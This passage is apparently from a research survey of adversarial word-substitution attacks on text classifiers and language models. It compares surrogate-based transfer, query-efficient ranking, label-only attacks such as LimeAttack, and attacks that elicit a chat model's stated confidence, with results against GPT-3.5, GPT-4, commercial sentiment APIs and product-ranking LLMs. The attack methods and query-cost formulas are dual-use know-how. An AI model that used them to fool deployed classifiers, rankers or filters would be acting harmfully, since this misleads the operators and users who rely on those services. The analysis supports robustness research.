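| BERT, IMDB | 90.9% | 87.9% to 90.2% | 13.6% |
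| Recurrent network, IMDB | 89.8% | 84.9% to 85.1% | 0.3% |
| Convolutional network, IMDB | 89.2% | 74.9% to 84.1% | 0.0% |
| BERT, SNLI | 89.4% | 59.3% to 67.7% | 4.0% |

On IMDB, the transferred texts hardly affected BERT. The true effect is probably a little larger than the table shows, because the transferred texts were all made from reviews that another model had classified correctly, and such reviews tend to be easier for BERT too.

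Transfer worked much better on SNLI, but some of those successes may not be real. The task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and changing one word can change the correct answer. In an example from Jin and colleagues, the premise describes a running kid in a red hat, and replacing "kid" with "girl" in "a kid is running" produces a sentence that no longer follows. Every accurate model will correctly change its answer after that replacement, so the altered text looks like a successful attack that transfers perfectly. Human judges gave the original and altered texts the same label 85% of the time on SNLI, compared with 92% on MR.

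Jin and colleagues also conclude that texts built on the most accurate model, BERT, transfer best. Their figures support this in only one of the four cases where texts built on BERT and on another model were tested against the same target. In the other three, texts built on the less accurate model transferred better, though in one case by only 0.2 points.

Yuan, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks against Neural Text Classifier*, compared 63 classifiers to find which differences between models stop a text from transferring. They varied one feature at a time and measured how much the fooling rate dropped, compared with the rate between two copies of the same model with different random starting weights. Under the PWWS attack, a difference in tokenisation (whether the model reads words, pieces of words or characters) lowered the rate by about 29 points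 on both MR and AG News, a set of news articles in four topics. A difference in architecture lowered it by 15 to 20 points, while the choice of word vectors and the number of layers had smaller effects. A second attack, based on a genetic algorithm, ranked the features in the same order, but none lowered the rate by more than 5 points.

Tokenisation may matter because it determines how similar two words are as inputs to a model. For example, substituting "flaw" for "flaws" worked on word-based models. The two words are nearly identical inputs to a character-based model, but they are separate vocabulary entries in a word-based one.

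Transfer also worked better in one direction than the other. The table gives the fooling rates on AG News with PWWS.

| Texts built on | Recurrent network | Convolutional network | BERT family |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 44.8% | 35.3% | 19.0% |
| Convolutional network | 34.3% | 44.2% | 16.9% |
| BERT family | 35.7% | 34.8% | 39.6% |

Texts built on older networks rarely fooled the BERT family, but texts built on the BERT family fooled the older networks about as often as texts built on other older networks did. Yuan and colleagues found that the BERT models spread their attention over more words, so changing a few keywords affected their predictions less. They suggest that pre-training on large amounts of text also helps these models resist attacks. Both differences would make it harder to fool a large language model with texts built on a small surrogate.

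### Several surrogates, and rules that need no target

Yuan and colleagues got better transfer by attacking the average output of several models. They chose the models with a genetic algorithm that favoured sets in which at least one member's texts transferred well to each target. Adding models beyond the sixth helped little. In some cases, texts built on a set fooled a target outside it more often than texts built on a second copy of that target did.

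They then used the six-model set to build a list of replacement rules. To score the rule that replaces word w with synonym w′, they made the swap in every training text containing w. They added the fall in the average logit of the correct label to the rises in the other logits, then averaged the result over the texts. To attack a new text, they applied the highest-scoring rules until they had changed 30% of the words. The scores determine both the order in which words are replaced and the synonyms used, and the attack needs no queries.

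| Target and dataset | Rules from six models | Rules from word counts | PWWS with queries to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 63 models, AG News | 69.0% | 39.6% | 69.1% |
| All 63 models, MR | 87.7% | 79.0% | 92.0% |
| BERT, AG News | 33.0% | 19.7% | 33.2% |
| BERT, MR | 58.3% | 45.1% | 78.5% |

On AG News, Yuan and colleagues' word-replacement rules matched an attack that made about 175 queries per text. The team produced them without any model, by counting how often each word occurs with each label in the training data. The counts suggest, for instance, that "web" occurred only in positive training reviews and "network" only in negative ones, so replacing "web" with "network" pushes a classifier trained on those reviews towards "negative". Much of what transfers between such classifiers therefore seems to be chance word patterns in their shared training set. A general-purpose language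 model prompted to classify has not learned the task from those few thousand reviews, so it is less likely to share those patterns.

### Texts built on open chat models

*DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad evaluation of the closed models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, tested whether adversarial texts built on other models also worked against them. It first used AdvGLUE, a benchmark of adversarial texts with human-checked labels, built mostly on BERT-like models. Some of these texts involved only small changes. For example, GPT-4 changed its answer on one sentence when "skilled" replaced "experienced".

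The researchers then made a new set, AdvGLUE++, by running TextFooler and four other word-level attacks on three open chat models: Alpaca 7B, Vicuna 13B and StableVicuna 13B. The attacks read the open model's probability for each possible answer and changed words until the model's prediction flipped. The table gives the closed models' accuracy on the finished texts. SST-2 is the sentiment task, and QQP asks whether two questions mean the same thing.

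| Texts | GPT-3.5, all tasks | GPT-4, all tasks | GPT-4, SST-2 | GPT-4, QQP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 79.1% | 87.6% | 87.4% | 91.9% |
| AdvGLUE | 67.4% | 78.2% | 69.9% | 92.2% |
| Built on Alpaca | 49.2% | 55.6% | 77.2% | 23.1% |
| Built on Vicuna | 50.4% | 59.0% | 84.6% | 68.8% |
| Built on StableVicuna | 59.7% | 63.3% | 78.6% | 51.0% |

Overall, texts built on open chat models worked much better against closed models than those in the older benchmark, AdvGLUE, though they worked less well on sentiment tasks. AdvGLUE also contains rewritten sentences and texts written by people, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the surrogate model.

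The QQP result looks suspicious because GPT-4 was right on only 23.1% of the texts built on Alpaca, whereas a model that was just guessing would be right about half the time. Replacing a word in one of two matching questions can easily change its meaning, and GPT-4 would then be correct to answer that the questions differ. The description of AdvGLUE++ includes no human check like the one for AdvGLUE, so its averages probably include both attacks that really transferred and texts whose correct answer had changed.

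*DecodingTrust* also counts every wrong answer as a successful attack, including those the model would have given anyway. For sentiment texts built on Vicuna, this gives GPT-4 an attack success rate of 15.4%. But GPT-4 was wrong on 12.6% of the unaltered texts, so the attack added about 3 percentage points. Some of the highest rates may come from very few texts. For one part of MNLI, the Vicuna results include 81.82% and 76.47%, which match 9 out of 11 and 13 out of 17.

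### How SEP-Attack builds a text

*SEP-Attack* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines several surrogates with a search that deliberately goes too far. It uses five classifiers: BERT, its relatives ALBERT and RoBERTa, a recurrent network and a convolutional network. When one is the target, the other four are the surrogates.

The attacker doesn't know which surrogate most resembles the target, so the attack tries several weightings. It generates many random weightings, each with four weights, and uses a determinantal point process, a method for choosing varied items, to pick four that differ from one another. The method favours groups of weightings whose vectors span a large volume. With only two surrogates, the pair (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) would score 0.64, while (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) would score 0.01. With four surrogates, any group of more than four weightings scores zero, so the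 method can pick at most four.

For each weighting v, the attack measures the surrogates' combined confidence in the correct label y:

δ(X, y, v) = Σ_n v_n × [M_n(X, y) − max over y′ ≠ y of M_n(X, y′)]

Here M_n(X, y) is the probability that surrogate n gives to label y. The score is positive when the surrogates favour the correct label and negative when they favour another. To rank the words, the attack deletes each word x in turn and sets its importance to −δ(X∖x, y, v).

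The attack doesn't follow that ranking strictly. To vary the texts, it draws the order from probabilities based on the importance scores I:

P = softmax(I × 10^⌈log₁₀(max I − min I)⌉)

Liu and colleagues include the power of ten to enlarge the differences between words, which are small in long texts, but as printed it shrinks them. If the scores span 0.02, the exponent is −1 and the factor is 0.1, so all the words get nearly the same probability. The code may use a different formula. The paper also describes the order as simply descending, in which case the factor would have no effect. But if the attack sampled from the printed formula, it took the words of long reviews in almost random order.

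The attack goes down the list and replaces each noun, verb, adjective or adverb with the synonym that lowers δ most. It continues until the text's distance from the original reaches 0.20, which is above the 0.15 limit for a finished text. It then undoes the least useful changes by trying each original word in turn, restoring the one that leaves δ lowest, and repeating this until the text is within the limit. The distance is probably the share of words changed, so in a 100-word review the attack would change about 20 words and then restore about five.

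Restoring words effectively ranks them a second time, and this ranking is better for this purpose because it measures each replacement within the altered text. In the earlier example, either "dreadful" or "awful" was enough to make a review negative, so deletion gave both words a score of zero. Once the attack has replaced both, restoring either one returns the label to "negative", so the attack keeps both replacements.

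Ten rounds with each of the four weightings give up to 40 candidates, from which the attack selects ten to send. It prefers candidates whose neighbours also fool the surrogates, because a text that works only with one exact wording may exploit a quirk that the target lacks. To make a neighbour, it swaps one of the changed words for the original word's closest synonym. The score of a candidate X′ is

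τ(X′) = −(1/m) × Σ over m neighbours X̃ of δ(X̃, y, v̄)

where v̄ weights all surrogates equally and m is 2% of the number of words, rounded up. A 20-word review gets one neighbour and a 215-word review gets five, so the score is a rough estimate.

### Results on language models and commercial services

The next table compares the attack success rate (ASR) of SEP-Attack with that of two other methods against three language models prompted to classify text. One, plain ensemble transfer, runs TextFooler on the combined surrogates and sends the resulting text to the target model. The other uses the replacement rules of Yuan and colleagues.

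| Target and dataset | SEP-Attack | Plain ensemble transfer | Replacement rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, AG News | 32.3% | 12.8% | 15.6% |
| GPT-3.5, Yelp | 64.4% | 16.3% | 14.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, AG News | 38.7% | 10.3% | 18.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, Yelp | 65.0% | 9.1% | 12.2% |
| Mistral 7B, AG News | 41.6% | 16.5% | 20.4% |
| Mistral 7B, Yelp | 72.9% | 16.8% | 22.3% |

SEP-Attack's attack success rate was more than double that of each of the other two methods in every comparison. GPT-3.5 was only slightly harder to fool than the two small open models. The replacement rules did poorly, as expected if they mainly exploit accidental patterns in a shared training set. Success rates may be higher on Yelp because its texts are longer. A 15% limit allows more than 20 word changes in an average Yelp review but only about six in an AG News article.

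These figures count an attack as successful if any of the ten texts fools the target, so they don't give the chance that a single text will work. Ten independent texts that each fooled GPT-3.5 on 9.8% of reviews would together reach 64.4%. The ten versions of a review are not independent, so the rate for a single text is probably higher than 9.8%, but it could still be far below 64.4%. Plain ensemble transfer was also allowed ten texts, but it may have had fewer distinct versions to send because, as Liu and colleagues note, TextFooler can run only once on each text.

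A control with random synonyms would help. If GPT-3.5 changed its answer on 2% of harmless rewordings, ten independent tries would give an ASR of 18% even if the synonyms were chosen at random. Liu and colleagues also don't report human judgements or similarity scores for the altered texts, and some of their printed examples change the meaning. One replaces "good performances" with "adequate performances", which is weaker praise, and another replaces "organisation" with "organisms".

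Liu and colleagues also attacked the sentiment services of Alibaba Cloud and Google Cloud with 100 Yelp reviews. SEP-Attack reached 64.1% on Alibaba and 75.3% on Google, while plain ensemble transfer reached 18.6% and 16.5%. The attacker doesn't know what data these commercial models were trained on, so the transfer can't depend entirely on a shared training set. Among attacks that searched each service directly, with 100 queries per review, the best reached 59.8% on Alibaba and 37.1% on Google. SEP-Attack's lead on Alibaba is about four reviews and could easily be chance, but its lead on Google is too large for that.

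### Ten texts against a hundred queries

On the classifiers that Liu and colleagues ran themselves, SEP-Attack also beat every attack that queried the target. The table shows the results against BERT, with average text lengths from Jin and colleagues.

| Dataset | Average length in words | SEP-Attack, 10 texts | TextFooler, 100 queries | Best query-based attack, 100 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
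| MR | 20 | 70.2% | 47.1% | 63.1% |
| AG News | 43 | 58.8% | 18.8% | 40.5% |
| Yelp | 152 | 93.0% | 14.8% | 45.9% |
| IMDB | 215 | 99.1% | 7.1% | 45.4% |

The rival methods get ten times as many queries, but their budget of 100 is still too small for TextFooler, whose deletion ranking alone uses it up on an average Yelp or IMDB review. When Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler against BERT with no query limit, its ASR was 93% on Yelp and 85% on IMDB. The two studies constrained replacements differently, but most of the drop to 14.8% and 7.1% surely comes from the budget.

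SEP-Attack's lead over its best rival grows with text length, from 7 points on MR to 54 on IMDB. MR is the fairest test, because ranking the words in a 20-word review leaves the rivals about 80 of their 100 queries for replacements. Even the modest lead there is notable for an attack that gets no feedback from the target until it sends its finished texts. An attacker limited to 100 queries on a long review would do better with text transfer than with any of these rivals. These results don't show that the surrogates find better replacements than a search of the target would with enough queries.

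The Yelp figure for the best rival, TextBugger, may also be a mistake, because TextBugger's three Yelp results are the same numbers as its three MR results in a different order. The next best attack reached 44.0%, so an error here would hardly change the conclusion.

### Which part of SEP-Attack does the work?

Liu and colleagues removed two parts of the method, one at a time. Replacing the varied weightings with random ones lowered the attack success rate against BERT on AG News from 58.8% to 57.3%. Dropping the selection of candidates lowered it to 58.4%, a difference of about two texts. Changing the number of neighbours made no consistent difference.

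On Yelp, the ASR in the same test was 89.7% with random weightings and 92.7% without selection. Measured from the full method's 93.0%, the varied weightings add 3.3 points and the selection adds 0.3. The test lists the full method at 99.1%, which makes both effects look larger, but that figure is its IMDB result and was probably copied by mistake. The main results and both of the tests that vary the settings give 93.0% on Yelp.

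Going past the distance limit has a larger effect. When the attack went only to a distance of 0.175 before restoring words, its attack success rate was 50.2% on AG News and 86.7% on Yelp, compared with 58.8% and 93.0% when it went to 0.200. Both versions had to meet the same final limit, so the gain came from having more replacements to choose between. This suggests that the deletion ranking alone often puts useful words too far down the list.

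No experiment runs SEP-Attack with the words in random order to test the ranking. The attack's success could therefore come mainly from the choice of synonyms, the restoring step or the ten attempts. The results are good evidence for building whole texts on several surrogates, but they provide little evidence of how much a surrogate ranking helps.

### Newer closed models

Most of these targets are old. GPT-3.5 was more than three years old when *SEP-Attack* appeared in April 2026, and Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B were small models even when they were released. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025), which tested GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, describes modern language models as hard to mislead with minor changes to the input.

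Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, attacked a more recent target, language models asked to rank products. They added up to 30 tokens of natural-sounding text to one product's description. The attack adds words instead of replacing them, but it is still text transfer, because they chose the tokens using the gradients and outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and then gave the finished description to other models. They shuffled the products for each trial and expected an average rank of 5.5 without an attack.

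| Model ranking the cameras | Average rank of the promoted product |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the surrogate) | 3.37 |
| Vicuna 7B | 3.32 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.49 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 3.92 |
| GPT-5.1 | 5.76 |

The text worked almost as well on the other open models as on the surrogate. On GPT-5.1, the promoted product ranked slightly lower than it would on average with no attack. Xing and colleagues say the attack still has a partial effect there, since an older attack did a little worse, at 5.95, but neither attack promoted the product. They don't claim the method works reliably on closed models.

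The result covers one product category and one surrogate. GPT-5.1 is closed, but it is also much larger and newer than the open targets, which are all about the size of the surrogate. A large, recent open model might have resisted just as well. The result also does not extend to other kinds of input. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) reports that transferred changes to images succeeded 69.2% of the time on Claude 4.6 and 76.5% on Claude 4.7.

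Transfer can also fail between open models. In *Someone Hid It!*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) used Qwen 1.5 4B to choose ten tokens that make a document harder for a search system to find when added to it, then tested the altered documents on seven open retrieval models. The share of relevant documents among the top 50 results fell most on the larger Qwen 1.5 model, from 44.2% to 37.5%, which fits the earlier finding that models from one family tend to agree more. On Qwen3-Embedding, a later model with a related name, it fell only from 33.3% to 32.9%. The researchers suspect, but did not test, that its developers trained it to withstand added text.

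## How does a surrogate ranking compare with searching the closed model directly?

A surrogate ranking saves the most queries when the text is long and each word has few possible replacements. On short texts it saves few queries and can even add some. An attacker who can make thousands of queries per text does better by searching the target without a fixed ranking, and one who attacks many similar texts can learn a good ranking from the target's outputs. Direct search takes many more queries when the target returns only labels, but most of those queries test replacements, and a better ranking only partly reduces their number.

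### What each order costs

Suppose a text has n words and the attacker tries k replacements for each word before moving to the next. Call a word vulnerable if one of its replacements flips the target's label. The first vulnerable word is at place t in the target ranking and at place s in the surrogate ranking. Leaving out the single query for the original text, the attack takes

- n + tk queries with the target ranking
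- sk queries with the surrogate ranking

The surrogate ranking is therefore cheaper when (s − t)k is less than n.

Suppose a 60-word review has 10 possible replacements per word, and the first vulnerable word is second in the target ranking and fourth in the surrogate's. Using the target ranking takes 80 queries, 60 to rank the words and 20 to test replacements. Using the surrogate ranking takes 40, all to test replacements, and it would still use fewer queries than the target ranking if it placed the word as low as seventh.

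Random order doesn't need ranking queries either. If three of the 60 words are vulnerable, the first of them is at position 61/4, or 15.25, on average, so the attack takes about 153 queries. In this example, even a surrogate ranking too poor to beat the target's own could be much better than no ranking.

A surrogate ranking saves queries overall if it makes the attack try fewer than n/k extra words, where n is the number of words in the text and k is the number of replacements tried per word. That allows 21 extra words for a 215-word review with 10 replacements per word, but none for a 20-word review with 50. The Explain2Attack results fit this pattern. Against BERT, extra replacement queries offset about half of the queries saved on ranking for long IMDB reviews and all of them for short MR reviews.

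The formula assumes that one replacement is enough. If the attacker has to change several words, s and t become the places of the last word needed, and the surrogate has to rank all of those words well. Suppose the label flips only after two particular words change, and the later one is third in the target ranking but tenth in the surrogate's. The attack then takes 90 queries with the target ranking and 100 with the surrogate's. Random order also takes more queries when several words must change. If all three vulnerable words must change, the last comes up at place 45.75 on average, after about 458 queries.

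The formula also assumes the attacker knows which replacement to keep at each step. With label-only access, they may discard a useful replacement and move on from a word they needed to change, so the formula gives only the minimum number of queries.

Quotas and the risk of detection are better reasons to save queries than fees, which are rarely the main constraint. *A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* estimates that 1,000 queries of 500 characters to Google's language service cost between $0.50 and $1. At that price, the 40 queries that the surrogate saves in the example would cost at most four cents.

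### Searching without a fixed ranking

An attacker who can see the target's scores doesn't have to choose the order of word changes in advance. Yoo and colleagues compared ranking with searches that reconsider every word after each change. The simplest, greedy search, keeps only the best text at each step, while beam search keeps the b best.

They also tested two methods that maintain a population of 60 altered texts for up to 20 rounds. The genetic algorithm combines the more successful texts. Particle swarm optimisation changes each text at random and mixes it with its own best version so far and the best text in the population.

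Doubling the length of a text roughly doubles the number of queries a ranked attack needs and quadruples the number for greedy and beam search. With W words and T replacements per word, a ranked attack takes on the order of W × T queries, greedy search takes W² × T, and beam search with a beam width of b takes b times as many as greedy search.

The table shows results against BERT on the longer Yelp reviews. The number in brackets is the average number of queries per successful attack.

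| Search | Nearest word vectors | WordNet | HowNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 29.9% (61) | 53.9% (118) | 72.3% (279) |
| Ranking by gradient norm | 33.2% (55) | 53.7% (94) | 77.6% (189) |
| Ranking by deletion | 33.7% (189) | 54.3% (238) | 91.9% (364) |
| Greedy search | 39.5% (810) | 63.2% (1,480) | 93.2% (3,668) |
| Beam search, b = 8 | 42.7% (5,546) | 67.3% (9,674) | 95.6% (19,810) |
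| Genetic algorithm | 37.6% (5,098) | 62.1% (8,257) | 89.3% (11,015) |
| Particle swarm | 47.2% (20,279) | 74.9% (28,971) | 96.6% (62,346) |

The source of replacement words affected the attack success rate (ASR) more than the search method did. Switching from word vectors to HowNet raised the deletion ranking's ASR by 58 points, while the best and worst searches with word vectors were 17 points apart. Yoo and colleagues complain that researchers often introduce a new search method together with new rules for replacements, which makes it unclear which change raised the ASR.

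Extra queries also bring diminishing returns. Beam search took five to seven times as many queries as greedy search and gained two to four points. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the problem may be approximately submodular for models such as BERT, meaning roughly that a replacement adds less when the attacker has already made others. Greedy search tends to work well on such problems.

The gradient ranking is the closest thing here to a surrogate ranking because it needs no queries to rank words. But it doesn't really test one, since Yoo and colleagues took the gradients from the target itself. With word vectors and WordNet, its attack success rate came within 0.6 points of the deletion ranking's, and it used less than 40% as many queries. With HowNet, its success rate was 14 points lower.

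Most of that saving comes from skipping the ranking queries, and random order skips them too. The gradient ranking took 10% to 32% fewer queries than random order. These figures are rough because they cover only successful attacks, so a method that succeeds only on easy texts will appear to need few queries.

Yoo and colleagues also plotted attack success rate against the query budget. At the smallest budgets, random order and the gradient ranking did better than deletion because they need no ranking queries. With slightly larger budgets, deletion overtook random order. On Yelp and MR, greedy and beam search eventually overtook all the ranked attacks, while the success rates of the genetic algorithm and the particle swarm rose more slowly at first.

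On SNLI, the ranking queries didn't help. With word vectors, greedy search took 7 queries per success against BERT and had an ASR of 19.8%, while the deletion ranking took 22 and had an ASR of 18.5%. So few replacements passed the checks that trying them all took fewer queries than deleting each word first.

Yoo and colleagues recommend beam search for texts of a sentence or two, and a greedy attack with a word ranking for longer texts or when time is short. If efficiency doesn't matter, they recommend beam search or a particle swarm for long texts too. Surrogate rankings are therefore most useful on long texts, where ranking is the best choice anyway. This advice assumes that the attacker can see the model's scores.

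### Recovering an order from labels

With label-only access, LimeAttack gets its ranking from the target's labels for randomly masked copies of the text. For each copy j, let y_j be 1 if the target keeps its original label and 0 otherwise, and let v_ij be 1 if word i is still present in the copy. Zhu and colleagues fit the linear model

g_j = θ₀ + Σ_i θ_i × v_ij

by choosing the coefficients that minimise

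Σ_j π_j × (y_j − g_j)² + Ω(θ)

π_j is the weight of copy j, and Ω penalizes the number of non-zero coefficients. The coefficient θ_i is the importance of word i.

In the earlier review, "A dreadful, awful film", deletion gives every word a score of zero because either adjective is enough to make the review negative. Suppose instead that each word has a one-half chance of being masked independently in each copy. Copies that keep "dreadful" are always negative, while copies that lose it are negative only if they keep "awful", which happens half the time. Over many copies and without the penalty, "dreadful" therefore gets a coefficient of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, as does "awful", and "film" gets zero.

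LimeAttack makes only as many copies as the text has words. With four copies of this review, there is a 32% chance that no copy masks both adjectives. All the labels are then the same, and the ranking is empty. With 20 copies of a 20-word review that has two such words, the chance is 0.3%. That chance rises to 44% if the copies mask only a fifth of the words.

The weights π are meant to favour copies close to the original, but they may have little effect. Zhu and colleagues set π = exp(−d²/σ²) with σ = 25 and use cosine similarity for d. Since cosine similarity is at most 1, every weight would be between 0.998 and 1, unless their code puts d on a different scale.

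With 100 queries per text, LimeAttack had an attack success rate of 29.2% against BERT on MR, compared with 26.5% to 27.0% for four other label-only attacks. Those four start with a heavily altered text that the target already misclassifies, then work back towards the original. On SST-2, AG News and a set of Yahoo questions, LimeAttack beat the best of the four by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points.

LimeAttack's ASR of 37.4% on Yahoo is puzzling, because those texts average 151 words. Ranking a typical text with one masked copy per word would use up the query budget before the attack tried a replacement. Perhaps many of the texts are much shorter than average, or the count leaves out some of the ranking queries.

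Replacing LIME with more elaborate explanation methods didn't help at 100 queries. Zhu and colleagues tried SHAP and a decision tree, and the attack success rates of all three methods were within half a point of one another. At 2,000 queries, SHAP and the decision tree did about two points better than LIME. When the target returns scores, LIME has no advantage over deletion. The two methods reduced BERT's accuracy by about the same amount, but LIME changed 17.4% of the words and deletion changed 16.3%.

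#### The price of having no scores

Zhu and colleagues also compared LimeAttack with TextFooler, which uses the target's scores, with no query limit on either attack. Against BERT on MR, the ASRs were nearly the same, at 47.6% for LimeAttack and 46.5% for TextFooler, but LimeAttack averaged 821 queries and TextFooler averaged 51. In the other six comparisons, LimeAttack used 3 to 21 times as many queries as TextFooler, usually for a similar ASR.

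Part of the difference arises because LimeAttack keeps ten altered texts at each step instead of one. Ranking the words in an MR review takes only about 20 of those 821 queries. A surrogate ranking would save those 20, plus any replacement queries that a better order avoids. An attacker with label-only access might gain more by also using the surrogate's scores to decide which replacements to keep, but the two models would then have to agree more closely, as they must for altered texts to transfer between them.

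Ni, Gong and Liu (2025), in *Cross-Entropy Attacks to Language Models via Rare Event Simulation*, argue that word rankings are often ineffective, and their attack does not use one. It starts by giving all the permitted substitutes for a word the same probability. It then samples 100 altered texts, scores them on the target model and keeps roughly the best half. Each substitute's new probability is the fraction of the kept texts that contain it. If "formidable" replaces "dreadful" in 30 of 50 kept texts, its probability becomes 0.6. After up to 50 rounds, the attack picks the most probable substitute for each word.

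This method evaluates replacements in combination, which no deletion ranking does, and Ni and colleagues report better attacks than existing methods. But 50 rounds of 100 texts take 5,000 queries, so an attacker with 100 queries could complete only one round. When the target returns only labels, an altered text scores zero unless the target misclassifies it, so the first round is informative only if at least one of the 100 random texts succeeds.

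#### Language models prompted to classify

Zhu and colleagues tested LimeAttack against language models on 100 MR reviews, with 100 queries per review. The attack success rate was 61% on GPT-3, 52% on DeBERTa, 42% on BART, 28% on Flan-T5 and 25% on ChatGPT. Size alone didn't protect GPT-3, which was by far the largest of the models whose size is known for certain. The models that classified the original reviews most accurately were generally the hardest to fool.

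Four of 20 texts that LimeAttack had built against BERT also fooled ChatGPT. This 20% is not directly comparable with the 25% success rate from attacking ChatGPT directly, because it counts only texts that had already fooled BERT. If LimeAttack fooled BERT on about 29% of reviews, as in the main test, transfer would succeed on only about 6% of all reviews. It would also take one query to ChatGPT per text instead of up to 100. With only four successes, the true transfer rate could be much higher or lower.

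### Learning the order from other texts

The cost formula assumes that the words in each text are ranked from scratch. An attacker with hundreds of texts can do less work per text by reusing earlier results, because words such as "dreadful" recur.

*CRank* (Chen and Liu, 2021) scores each word once and reuses the score in every later text. It masks all the other words rather than the word being scored. To score "dumb", for example, it queries the target with "dumb" surrounded by placeholder words and uses the target's confidence in the label as the score. If 45 of the 60 words in a new review already have scores, ranking them all takes 15 queries instead of 60.

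On average over three datasets and two older classifiers, the attack success rate (ASR) was 65.9%, with 25 queries per success. The usual ranking, which masks one word at a time, reached 66.9% with 102 queries per success. Results differed widely between datasets, as shown here with queries per success in brackets.

| Dataset | Average length in words | Usual ranking | CRank |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 17 | 75.9% (23) | 75.6% (12) |
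| AG News | 38 | 51.5% (50) | 59.4% (21) |
| IMDB | 266 | 73.2% (233) | 62.8% (43) |

CRank saved the most queries on IMDB but lost ten points there. A score that ignores context can't reflect a negation such as "not dreadful" or the many other words that support the label in a long review. On AG News, the reusable scores beat the usual ranking by eight points, which Chen and Liu attribute to the dataset having more than two labels.

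The 75% saving probably wouldn't carry over to synonym attacks. Chen and Liu changed characters inside a word, for example by inserting an invisible one, so that the target no longer recognised it. Any such edit has much the same effect, so they had little need to try several. In the query formula, k is then close to 1 and ranking accounts for nearly all the queries. With 10 or 50 synonyms to try per word, the same saving on ranking would be a much smaller share of the total.

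They also tried raising a word's score slightly when it contributed to a success and lowering it when it didn't. This raised the attack success rate only from 65.9% to 66.1%. Re-ranking all the remaining words after each change raised it to 78.3%, but took 253 queries per success.

*A Simple Yet Efficient Method for Adversarial Word-Substitute Attack* uses earlier attempts more directly. The attacker records every altered text sent to the target and whether it worked. A logistic regression then estimates how strongly each word is associated with success, and the attacker ranks the words of the next text by those estimates. Only the first text needs a deletion ranking. The ranking step uses only labels, so it could also work when the target returns no scores.

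A second step uses scores to narrow the choice of replacements. When a replacement lowers the target's confidence, the attacker records the direction from the old word's vector to the new one's. For the next word, the attacker considers 100 nearby words but sends the target only the 30 whose vectors lie in the most similar direction.

Together, the two steps reduced TextFooler's average queries against BERT from 1,134 to 404 on IMDB, from 827 to 471 on Yelp and from 357 to 188 on AG News, or by a factor of 1.8 to 2.8. BERT's accuracy after the attack was about the same or lower. The paper's claim of 3 to 30 times fewer queries depends on much larger savings for a genetic algorithm, whose settings the researchers also changed.

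The ranking step alone reduced the queries on IMDB from 1,134 to 430, which was most of the saving. Since a deletion ranking takes only about 216 queries on these reviews, the learned order must also have reduced the replacement queries by about half. Yet the attack changed 8.7% of the words, up from 6.1%. Perhaps the learned order favours words with few permitted synonyms, which take few queries to try.

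This saving is far larger than the 107 queries that Explain2Attack saved against BERT on the same dataset, although the two experiments may differ in other details. Once the attacker has processed enough texts, an order learned from the target takes no ranking queries, like a surrogate ranking, and it reflects the target's own behaviour. A surrogate has a clearer advantage before the attacker has any past queries to learn from, or when they want to alter only one text.

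### Asking the model how confident it is

A chat model may still express its confidence in words when its probabilities are hidden. Formento, Foo and Ng (2025), in *Confidence Elicitation*, used this to attack language models when they could see only the output label. They asked the model for 20 guesses at the label for sentiment and news topics, and 6 for StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions. In a second prompt, they asked it to rate its confidence in each guess from "Highest" to "Lowest".

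They then converted the ratings into points, from 5 for "Highest" to 1 for "Lowest", and divided each label's points by the total. Suppose the model guesses "negative" three times with "High" confidence, worth 4 points each, and "positive" once with "Low" confidence, worth 2. If we ignore some small constants in the formula, the score for "negative" is 12/14, or 86%.

The model's scores show the attacker partial progress. In one example, Llama 3 8B rated a review positive, with a score of 0.13 for "negative". Replacing "refreshingly" with "blithely" raised that score to 0.33, then replacing "look" with "heed" raised it to 0.78 and flipped the label. An attacker who saw only labels would have concluded that the first replacement did nothing. The resulting phrase, "a blithely serious heed at young women", passed an automatic similarity check but isn't good English.

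In the main experiment, the attack picked at most five words per text in random order and kept a replacement if the model's stated confidence fell. The next table compares it with two label-only attacks that start from a heavily altered text. The last column shows a version of the main attack that first ranks the words by how much deleting each one changes the stated confidence. Numbers in brackets are average queries per successful attack.

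| Target and dataset | TextHoaxer | SSPAttack | Stated confidence, random order | Stated confidence, deletion ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, SST-2 | 8.4% (171) | 9.7% (83) | 19.7% (26) | 28.3% (36) |
| Llama 3 8B, AG News | 19.4% (100) | 26.7% (153) | 30.7% (42) | 34.1% (68) |
| Llama 3 8B, StrategyQA | 24.7% (52) | 29.7% (20) | 45.7% (11) | 44.8% (17) |
| Mistral 7B, SST-2 | 16.1% (184) | 14.1% (73) | 17.9% (25) | 23.0% (33) |
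| Mistral 7B, AG News | 26.4% (77) | 20.0% (159) | 38.3% (43) | 49.6% (69) |
| Mistral 7B, StrategyQA | 26.2% (46) | 31.0% (21) | 39.3% (11) | 43.9% (18) |

Even when it targeted words in random order, the attack beat both rivals in all six cases and took fewer queries per success. But each reading of the model's confidence takes two prompts, so if Formento and colleagues counted the pair as one query, the true number of calls is about twice as high. On StrategyQA, the attack would then need slightly more calls than SSPAttack, unless they ran SSPAttack with the same pair of prompts.

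The deletion ranking raised the ASR in five of the six cases, by 3 to 11 points, and took 35% to 62% more queries. The limit of five words probably explains why order mattered so much, because five random words can easily miss the important ones.

A surrogate ranking could choose the five words in this attack without extra queries to the target, and the stated confidence could then guide the replacements. The ranking would have to be good enough to keep most of the gain from deletion. Formento and colleagues didn't test this. They chose deletion because attention and saliency require access to the model's internals, but an attacker would have that access with a surrogate.

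The stated confidence doesn't have to be very accurate for the attack to work. On SST-2, Llama's confidence ratings separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On StrategyQA, the AUROC was only 0.66, but the attack succeeded much more often there. Llama answered only about 60% of those questions correctly, so many of its answers may have been easy to change.

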